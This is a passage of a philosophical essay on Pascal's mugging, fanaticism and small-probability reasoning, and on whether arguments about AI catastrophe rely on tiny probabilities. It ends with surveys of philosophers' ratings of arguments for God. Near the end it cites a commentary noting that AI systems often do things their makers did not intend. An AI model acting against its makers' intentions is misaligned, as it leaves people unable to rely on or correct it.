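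Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more flexible adjustment in a 2011 blog post called *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He treats a claim about a huge benefit as a rough measurement, to be averaged with what you already believed about such benefits. The less precise the measurement, the less weight it gets. Suppose that before hearing the claim you thought the value of an action was probably near 0, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates its value at 1,000, with a standard error of 1,000. The weight on each figure is one divided by the square of its spread, so the adjusted estimate is

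(0 × 1 + 1,000 × 1/1,000²) / (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ 0.001

An estimate of 1 with an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. When the error grows along with the claim, more extravagant claims count for less. Good evidence still matters, since an estimate of 1,000 with an error of only 1 would shrink only to 500.

This is a good way to treat a charity that gets an astonishing result by multiplying a string of guesses. Against the mugger, however, it works mostly because it assumes a bell curve. The curve puts a true value of 1,000 a thousand standard deviations from the average, so it rules out such values almost completely before the mugger makes a claim. A prior that left more room for extreme values would shrink the estimate less, and you would need a reason for choosing one prior over the other.

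Hiller and Hasan dramatize this difficulty. Their Pascal says that his credence in a promise of x days of bliss is 1/(1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says his Boss has assured him that 2ˣ others like him are silently promising Pascal the same x days. Pascal gives this story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but it still makes the expected value infinite. He can escape by switching to a credence that falls exponentially as x grows, but when the mugger asks why he didn't start with that one, Pascal admits that he chose it to keep his wallet.

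### Replies that refuse the gamble at any price

Pascal might instead treat one chance in 10 quadrillion as zero. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, traces discounting small probabilities at least as far back as a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, arguing partly that you only live once. Maximizing expected value is a good policy if you can repeat a gamble until the wins make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win from gambles like the mugger's.

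In the simplest version that Kosonen describes in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, you assume that very improbable outcomes will not happen and then maximize expected value over the rest. But any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it finely enough. In Hiller and Hasan's example, a mugger might be about to knock Pascal out, but the chance that he will do it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny. If Pascal ignored each of those chances, he would have no reason to step back.

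Tarsney describes a better version, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option up to some total probability, such as 0.01%. How finely you divide the outcomes no longer matters, but small risks can still add up. Someone who ignored a 0.01% risk of death every day for 30 years would have about a two-in-three chance of dying in that time.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks that people may ignore possibilities for being outlandish, but not for being improbable. An outlandish possibility is one that could occur only if some theory they scarcely believe were true. He imagines a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if you hand over your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week later. Kaczmarek would take that gamble but refuse the mugger's, even if the two had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but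 it would not overturn anyone's picture of the world, as the mugger's interdimensional magic would.

This explains the different reactions well, though people may also be reacting to a difference in probability, since the chance of snow in Los Angeles is far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. But Kaczmarek's rule would let people ignore a claim because they find it outlandish, however much is at stake and even if the claim happens to be true. What seems outlandish depends on what a person already believes, much as James's dead hypotheses depended on upbringing.

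Another option is to put a ceiling on value, as some decision theorists do. Bostrom's Pascal gives up his wallet partly because he thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. Given the probability he assigns to the mugger's promise, any ceiling below the value of 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 27 trillion years, would justify keeping the wallet. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require a ceiling in any case.

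A ceiling that high would not protect someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger was telling the truth. A low ceiling has unpleasant consequences. As the world approaches it, extra lives count for less and less, so saving a thousand people could matter less merely because many other people are already happy. Tarsney adds that a ceiling can encourage gambles on small changes in probability. Someone who expects the future to be close to the ceiling may prefer a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it to a certain benefit along the way, because the benefit would add little to such a good future.

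In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) had earlier proposed a rule that does not use expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Tarsney's rule permits any option that no other option dominates.

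By itself, this rule permits far too much. You could choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because neither dominates the other. But Tarsney shows that the rule becomes much stricter once you account for your uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose you are 95% confident that the value of everything you cannot affect lies within a range equal to 1,000 lives. You can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favors the gamble if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and stochastic dominance requires you to take it above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favors it above 0.025%, but dominance requires you to take it only above about 0.3%, so you may refuse when the chance is between those two figures.

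When the alternative is to save one life for certain, there is also a probability below which dominance never requires the long shot, however large the prize. Tarsney estimates that this threshold is no higher than about one in a billion. The mugger's one in 10 quadrillion is well below that. But the threshold falls as background uncertainty grows, and Tarsney thinks we are much more uncertain about the total value in the universe than his estimate assumes. Whether you may refuse a long shot could therefore depend on how unsure you are about the value in distant galaxies.

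Hiller and Hasan keep expected value but consider what might happen if Pascal refuses. A second stranger might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he turned the first one down. Pascal has no more reason to believe in the first stranger's generosity than in the second's, so the two possibilities cancel out, much as rival gods are supposed to in the wager. The mugger drew attention to only one of them. Ordinary small risks don't cancel out this way. Driving a car is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, so Hiller and Hasan can still count that risk.

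The cancellation has to be exact or nearly exact. If the mugger's promise makes his reward more likely than the second stranger's by one part in a trillion, he can enlarge the promise until that difference decides whether Pascal should pay. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that a promise does make the reward more likely, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's behavior gives Pascal no such reason to trust him, but they concede that perhaps Pascal should pay if the two possibilities did not cancel out.

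### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Each of these replies has a drawback, and some philosophers think accepting the gamble would be better. Fanaticism is the view that for any modest good that is certain, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, begins with a case called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other does research on computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's first reaction is "Surely not", but he defends the conclusion because he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

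One argument for it proceeds by small steps. In Kosonen's version, you have a year to live, and the devil offers you a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, then a thousand, and each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. To avoid this, you must refuse some trade that multiplies the reward by ten and only slightly lowers your chance of survival, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Wilkinson admits that many readers would refuse a trade.

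His stronger arguments concern things that your choice cannot affect. Kosonen gives a simplified version involving a distant planet, shown here with small numbers. You can either create one happy life for certain or take a 28% chance of creating four. You don't know how many happy lives the planet contains, but you know that the gamble succeeds only if the planet contains none.

| | 28% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance |
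|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total if you take the sure thing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if you gamble | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both choices guarantee a total of at least one life. The gamble gives a 76% chance of at least two, against 72% for the sure thing, and is also more likely to reach three and four. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure thing. The same construction works when the chance is one in a billion rather than 28%, if the prize is a little over a billion lives. If the planet is irrelevant to what you should choose, the gamble must also be better without the planet, which is what fanaticism claims.

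Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that uncertainty about a place they can't affect changes what they ought to do. Wilkinson reaches a similar result with uncertainty about ancient Egypt, without assuming any link between the gamble and what happened there. He then uses the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble while uncertain about the Indus Valley, even though they know that years of research would make them drop that preference whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

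Kosonen shows that fanatics have a similar problem. Some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, have infinite expected value although every possible prize is finite. A fanatic who has played one will be disappointed with any prize and will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh gamble. Foreseeing this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, and so they pay to keep something they already had. She concludes that the debate is unresolved. However, the fanatic's problem depends on infinite expected values, while the planet argument needs only finite ones, so a fanatic has some grounds for blaming the problem on infinity.

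Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* attacks the opposite extreme from fanaticism without defending fanaticism itself. He notes that real choices rarely involve a tiny chance of success. For example, a voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, and a vote raises that chance very slightly. A consistent opponent of fanaticism should therefore prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small increase in the probability of a better outcome, however much better that outcome is. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. The table below has three equally likely states, and higher numbers are better.

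| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With three states, each trade adds one unit in every state and then takes four units away from one of them. Nobody would be tempted, because a one-third chance of a large loss is serious. With a quadrillion states, each trade offers an almost certain gain and a one-in-a-quadrillion risk of a huge loss. An opponent of fanaticism wants to accept such trades, but accepting the whole series leaves them worse off in every state than when they started.

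A cycle of a quadrillion trades will not bankrupt anyone, and Tarsney doesn't entirely rule out accepting such a cycle. He prefers a middle position on which rationality permits both taking these gambles and refusing them. People can then refuse each gamble as it comes, until their past choices commit them to accepting one. The argument from such cycles therefore doesn't seem to me to prove that Pascal must pay.

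### What the refusal to pay shows

Philosophers who discuss the mugging assume that nearly everyone would keep the wallet. Wilkinson suspects that such intuitions are mistaken, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

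These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who treats a 1% chance as zero. They are a much weaker reason to distrust someone who ignores one chance in 10 quadrillion, which almost never does any harm. Wilkinson's own arguments also rely on intuitions about probability, such as that a slightly lower chance of success is always worth accepting for a large enough prize. If people's intuitions about small chances are unreliable, this intuition is suspect too.

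A simpler explanation is that people think the mugger is lying. They may never multiply the promised payoff by its probability, and Laplace's argument suggests that they would be right not to be impressed by the payoff's size. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. If a calculation implies that someone should give their money to a mugger, they have some reason to suspect the calculation is wrong.

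Distrust cannot fully explain these refusals, because people also refuse when nobody could be lying. Tarsney offers a choice between a hundred years of excellent life and a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of something even better and instant death otherwise. The probability is stipulated, and he expects most people to take the hundred years however good the gamble's prize is. That refusal counts against the rule of maximizing expected value. It is not decisive, given what Wilkinson and Tarsney show about the alternatives, but it makes the rule a weak basis for demanding that a doubter give up something important.

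Refusal therefore needs different explanations in the cases of the wallet and the hundred years. Pascal would lose very little by paying, and his best reason to refuse is that the promise is not credible. In Tarsney's case the loss is enormous and the probability is known for certain, so the only reason to refuse is that a chance can be too small to justify a great sacrifice.

Neither reason helps much against a claim that has independent evidence and a probability of, say, 1%. Few defenders of discounting would set their threshold nearly that high, and Tarsney's dominance rule can require people to accept gambles at far lower odds. A critic therefore has to show that the claim's probability is tiny before comparing the argument to Pascal's mugging. Whether the probability is tiny is also at issue in muggings based on existential risk, such as the one in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes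 Again* (2021).

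## Whether arguments about AI catastrophe rest on tiny probabilities

In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind the methods that current AI systems use. Doctorow writes in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that Bengio kept insisting that AI might do terrible harm and that this possibility made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow saw this as Pascal's wager with AI in place of God. He objected that nobody who makes the bet can ever find out they have lost it. People have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a superhuman machine, he writes, and if it doesn't appear, they can always spend more.

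However, that money went into building AI, whereas Bengio was arguing for precautions against it. Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that superhuman AI is coming. Someone who is nearly certain of a danger doesn't need a wager-style argument to justify preparing for it, though Doctorow, who isn't worried about superhuman AI at all, would. So whether Bengio's warning is a Pascalian wager depends partly on how likely the listener thinks the danger is.

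### Three probabilities and a worked example

People who argue about whether the probabilities are tiny often have different probabilities in mind. One is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Another is the probability that a given action, such as a treaty or a year of someone's research, averts it. A third is the probability that humanity, if it survives, has an enormous number of descendants.

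Nobody can avert a catastrophe that was never going to happen, so an action can't lower the risk by more than the risk itself. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, and that if it is going to, one researcher's work has one chance in 10 million of preventing it. The work then lowers the risk by

0.1 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a researcher who cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 82 of them in expectation, but will almost certainly save nobody. A treaty that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million in expectation. These figures leave out people not yet born. The right-hand column below instead uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) future people.

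| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among 8.2 billion living people | Expected lives saved among 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 10 trillion |
| One in 100 million | 82 | 100 million |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.0000082 | 10 |

Each figure on the right is about 1.2 million times the one beside it. Someone who counts future people can therefore justify a large sacrifice even if it has almost no chance of success, while someone who counts only living people needs a fair chance.

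### How likely the people giving warnings think a catastrophe is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists other people's estimates: 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10–30% from Elon Musk, and above 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI says only that the chance is above zero. *We're all going to die?*, an international relations scholar's essay from the same weeks, adds an estimate of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. At a conference reported in The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance close to 100%.

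The figures are not strictly comparable, since Hubinger specified a period and an outcome and several of the others specified neither. But none of them is tiny, except possibly Altman's, which is too vague to interpret. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, at more than 95%. Yudkowsky has also disavowed multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff to justify work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

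*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, by the blogger Ozy Brennan, argues that concern about AI catastrophe doesn't generally rest on tiny probabilities. While researching a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. Their answers were 10%, 20%, or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the future was big enough to make up for it. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly how common celiac disease is, and people often reason about chances of that size. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you've forgotten which, you might well drop in to check, and no one would say you were relying on a tiny chance of a vast reward.

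Brennan's sample is informal, and its members chose their jobs because they think the danger is serious, so it is poor evidence of how large the danger is. It is still good evidence that these people don't rely on a tiny probability of catastrophe.

### Whether one person can make a difference

A reader who works in AI safety replied under Brennan's post with what they considered a better version of the comparison with Pascal's mugging: even if the risk is substantial, a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

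A story in the comments on Gregory Lewis's essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) shows that a high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself give people a reason to support a proposed remedy. Cassie, who has made 100 precise and varied predictions, all correct, now predicts that her country will probably explode. The only remedy is for every adult to stamp the same foot while saying "Abracadabra". One foot will save the country and the other will destroy it immediately, but nobody knows which is which. A politician starts a movement for stamping the left foot. The citizens have no reason to join, even though the catastrophe is likely, because stamping the left foot is as likely to kill them as to save them, and they would do better to ask Cassie which foot to use.

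Lewis's essay defends acting on small chances and proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely guard against risks of that size and are considered prudent for doing so. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of an engine failure. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure in simulators and make a plan before each take-off, although any one briefing does very little to prevent a crash. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy civilization, even though the chance of one hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. People also vote in large elections, an example Wiblin had earlier used in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* to defend careers spent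 on existential risk.

The researcher in the worked example, with one chance in 100 million, falls below Lewis's threshold. But Lewis recognizes that small risks add up, which is a problem for anyone who discounts them. He estimates that crossing a British road once without looking adds about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, and people cross roads every day. Small contributions to safety add up too. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each contributes a reduction of one in 10 million on average, equivalent to saving an expected 820 people alive today. It would be odd to praise the team's work but dismiss each member's contribution as a case of Pascal's mugging.

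This shows that a small individual contribution isn't enough to make an argument Pascalian, but it doesn't show that the team will achieve its 0.1 points. Aviation and elections have long records, and one commenter on Lewis's essay suggests that this separates a respectable small probability from a Pascalian one. If astronomers could show from good data that a telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, the commenter would accept the number. Another commenter describes estimating the effect of a year's work on AI safety by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are ten times too high, an apparent chance of one in 10 million is really one in a trillion.

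The guesses could also have the wrong sign. Safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or settle the field on a bad approach. Suppose a project has 10 chances in 100 million of averting a catastrophe and 9 of causing one. The net benefit is then the one in 100 million from the example, and it disappears if the first figure should be 9 rather than 10. Anyone deciding whether to join has to judge whether the work is more likely to avert a catastrophe or cause one, and a larger estimate of the danger doesn't help with that.

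Governments are better placed than individuals to reduce the risk. They can pass laws, inspect laboratories and negotiate with each other, so a government that thinks the risk is 10% can plausibly hope to reduce it noticeably. Brennan is mostly arguing about regulation, where the answer to the charge of relying on tiny probabilities is strongest. The commenter who works in AI safety, however, was talking about what one person should do with a career.

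### A future of ten quadrillion people

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, does use very small probabilities. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", or one in 100 million, is then worth at least 100 million lives.

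If future minds run on computers, his lower estimate of the number of possible lives is 10⁵². He calculates that even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by one in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, but correcting this error, a factor of ten billion, doesn't affect his conclusion. This is worrying because it means that no realistic discovery about what a project costs, or how likely it is to work, could change the answer either.

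Bostrom does not think catastrophe is improbable, though he allows that a particular action may have only a minute effect on the risk. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, and he admits that these estimates are subjective. He also assumes that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second destroys everything that might have come later. A reader who disagrees with Parfit can ignore the right-hand column of the table.

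Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses Bostrom's numbers to construct a mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, the stranger says, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save the world by buying him a pint. The story involves no magic, and Pascal chooses his own probabilities for it: one in a billion for the plague and one in a million for the rest. Multiplied together, these give one in a quadrillion. With Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

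Pascal then objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, with a 99% chance of extinction before the billion years are up. The mugger divides by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a beer. Once Pascal has paid, the mugger warns him that the same reasoning will now apply to everything else he does. One route to the shops passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop on that route has soothing blue packaging, which might keep some future leader from a rash decision. The mugger answers that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, so Pascal must still choose where to buy his groceries based on how the choice might affect humanity's survival.

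Pascal gave in too soon over the 99%. Spread evenly across ten million centuries, a 99% chance of extinction comes to about one in two million per century, which is far safer than anyone in the AI debate thinks the present one is. Suppose instead that every century carries a 10% risk. A humanity that survives this century can then expect, on average,

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

more centuries. At a billion lives each, that is 9 billion future people instead of 10¹⁶, about as many as are alive now. The researcher's one in 100 million is worth 90 of them, on top of the original 82. Counting everyone, living and future, the pint is worth about eight hours of life, which is not bad for £2 but hardly makes Pascal a hero.

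One reader made this point in reply to Brennan, under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The reader agrees that a 10% chance of extinction is a good reason for concern about living people and the next few generations, but says the small probability critics have in mind is the chance that septillions of people will ever exist. That chance gets smaller if extinction soon is likely, so on this account a high estimate of extinction risk makes the comparison with Pascal more apt. Thorstad's series on how such calculations become inflated, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also starts with risk that accumulates over time.

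Bostrom's defenders can answer that this century may be unusually dangerous, and that people who get through it may be safe for a very long time. Even a 1% credence in that would leave an expected future of 10¹⁴ lives, and the researcher's work would still be worth a million lives. But the chance that the researcher averts extinction and that the vast future then follows falls to one in 10 billion. Lewis, who defends small probabilities, says this chance seems reasonably Pascalian to him.

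### When almost any cost looks tolerable

Critics have an objection that applies even if the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. A September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, warns that once human extinction is on one side of a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They note that even without counting future people, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify multiplying government spending on the problem many times over, and perhaps stopping AI development.

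They are right about the size of the numbers. A 1% chance of losing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million, more than the population of France. But a policy's benefit is only the part of the risk it removes. A law that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 82,000 people in expectation, and if it also delayed medicines that would have saved 100,000, it would do more harm than good. So when the calculation counts only living people, ordinary harms can outweigh the benefits. If it includes 10¹⁶ future people, the same law would save 100 billion lives in expectation, and no delay to medicine could outweigh that. The complaint damages Bostrom's argument far more than Hubinger's or Brennan's.

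The commentary offers a better model from 1942, when scientists working toward the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked out that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first test went ahead three years later. They didn't let the fear decide anything until they had evidence, but they did the physics because of what would happen if they were wrong, before anyone had shown that ignition was likely. The enormous stakes gave them a reason to investigate, which is the least of what Pascal wanted from his readers. *We're all going to die?* casts doubt on the percentages but similarly holds that even minuscule odds would be worth discussing, given the consequences.

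AI has no equivalent of Bethe's calculation, so the two sides disagree about who has to prove their case. Brennan thinks that uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone is itself a reason for heavy regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject, and that people who want restrictions must first justify their probability estimates.

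### Whether the estimates are worth anything

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can reliably estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from other drivers' accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to use in this way. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of smaller ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%.

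A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't do much to show that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under one common scoring rule, they would each need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first was likely to score noticeably better, and under another about a trillion. So someone who habitually inflates tiny risks to 1% could have an excellent reputation. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

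Others made the point more bluntly after Hubinger's post. Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert measurement.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets others check later who was right about AI progress, and that it can be combined with scenario planning and other tools. That is true of progress, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 100 million forecasts for extinction. A reader of the original essay raised a stronger objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know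 this if nobody can estimate the risk.

Their argument also can't establish that the probability is tiny. An unreliable estimate of 10% might be too high or too low, and Bostrom observes that a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. If you think there is only a 1% chance that Hubinger's reasoning is sound, and the risk is at least 10% if it is, then your credence in catastrophe should be at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000. That is far above the threshold below which Lewis would start to worry about Pascal's mugging.

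The same reasoning would apply to any confident prediction, even one made without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what you would do if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. You would ask for their evidence, and if they had none, you would not settle on 0.8% just because they had predicted it. To treat AI differently, a doubter needs some reason to think that Hubinger knows more about AI than these two computer scientists know about aliens.

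The more useful critics examine how AI might cause a disaster. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends this approach. It finds little evidence that AI systems act on motives of their own, but still concludes that software can do terrible damage in human hands. It favours planning for catastrophes that fall short of extinction. If only the living count, a catastrophe that killed a billion people would be about an eighth as bad as extinction, so the case for preparing loses little by this change. In Bostrom's calculation, which also counts future people, such a catastrophe would be a tiny fraction as bad. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses the percentages as late-night dormitory talk, but warns fellow sceptics against dismissing the danger too, because AI systems work much faster than people and often do things their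 makers didn't intend. This is ordinary evidence that would be relevant even if the stakes were modest.

A doubter unconvinced by this evidence might put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at one in a million. Eliminating the danger would then save 8,200 living people in expectation, which could justify a research program but not a halt to the technology. One researcher, with the same one-in-10-million chance of preventing the catastrophe as before, would save less than a thousandth of a life in expectation. The malaria charity in Dyson's Wager could do as much with $2. Adding ten quadrillion future people raises the researcher's expected contribution to 1,000 lives, but the doubter would have to give up a career for one chance in 10 trillion of saving them.

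## Surveys of philosophers and AI experts

### How philosophers rate arguments for God

The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion and theologians to rate arguments for and against God's existence on a scale from very weak to very strong. Tobia reports in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* that theists and atheists each rated the arguments for their own view more highly than the other group did.

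Respondents saw only the name of each argument, such as "the argument from beauty". Tobia points out that theists may therefore have recalled the best version of each argument for God, and atheists may have recalled a worse one.

Such ratings would be hard to interpret for the wager. *Doxastic biases and arguments for religion (and other things)* (2012), an Evolving Thoughts blog post about De Cruz's results, defines a strong argument as one whose premises, if true, make its conclusion very probable. The wager isn't meant to make God's existence more probable, so a philosopher could call it very weak as an argument for theism and still consider it a good reason to go to mass.

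Pragmatic arguments, the family that includes Pascal's wager, did fairly well in a later survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll by an online index of philosophy research, include the answers of 1,025 philosophers who were asked which argument for theism is strongest. They could choose more than one:

| Argument | Share who accepted it or leaned toward it as the strongest |
|---|---|
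| Cosmological | 20.9% |
| Design | 17.7% |
| Pragmatic | 14.2% |
| Moral | 9.4% |
| Ontological | 8.9% |

Most of these philosophers had volunteered to answer extra questions. Among the roughly 300 who got this question in their required set, 14.9% favored the cosmological argument, which infers God from the existence of the universe, and 13.3% favored the pragmatic one, a difference of about five people. When the organizers adjusted for gender and specialization, the pragmatic argument came first.

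Philosophers who chose the pragmatic argument may have thought it weak but better than the others, since two-thirds of those polled were atheists. An atheist who thinks that nothing counts as evidence for God might well choose the one argument that doesn't claim to offer any. "Pragmatic" is also a loose label that covers the wager, James's defence of believing ahead of the evidence, and the claim that religious people lead happier lives.

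Neither survey shows that an argument changed anyone's mind. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share who accepted or leaned toward theism rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. Some may have converted while others lost their faith, but no argument for God seems to have persuaded many of them in those eleven years.

### Two mirrored arguments

Tobia ran an experiment in which people read the arguments in full. In June 2013, 64 readers of a philosophy of religion blog, all with a background in philosophy or theology, judged two versions of the modal ontological argument. The argument concerns a being that is all-knowing, all-powerful, perfectly good and necessary, meaning that it exists in every possible world if it exists in any. If such a being is possible, it exists in some possible world, and therefore in every world, including ours.

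The other version starts from the premise that it is possible that no such being exists. If so, some possible world lacks the being, and therefore every world does, including ours. Each participant read both versions in random order, said whether each was valid (whether the conclusion followed from the premises), and rated its strength from 1 to 10.

Among theists, 88% called the argument for God valid, but only 65% said the same of the parallel argument against. Agnostics and atheists showed no significant difference between the two arguments, but there were only about ten people in each group, too few to show that they were more impartial. On average, theists rated the argument for God 2.43 points stronger than the argument against, agnostics rated it 0.43 points stronger, and atheists rated it 1.20 points weaker. The three groups disagreed mostly about the argument for God, since their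 ratings of the argument against did not differ significantly. The overall pattern remained when Tobia took account of education and specialization.

Theists have a reasonable defence of their strength ratings. Anyone confident that God exists should find it more credible that God could exist than that God might not, and an argument with a more credible premise is a better argument. Tobia has some sympathy for this reply but notes that it doesn't explain the validity ratings, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. The argument against God does take more logical steps, so some theists may have failed to follow it.

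The ontological argument doesn't depend on the size of any reward, so Tobia's experiment is only indirect evidence about the wager. But it suggests that the division in De Cruz's ratings is not entirely due to people recalling different versions of an argument. The same design would suit the wager well, because James already wrote a parallel version in which the Mahdi makes the offer. Researchers could show Christians and atheists both Pascal's offer and the Mahdi's, with the same infinite reward, and see whether the Christians found the Mahdi's reasoning worse.

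### What comes first, the belief or the rating

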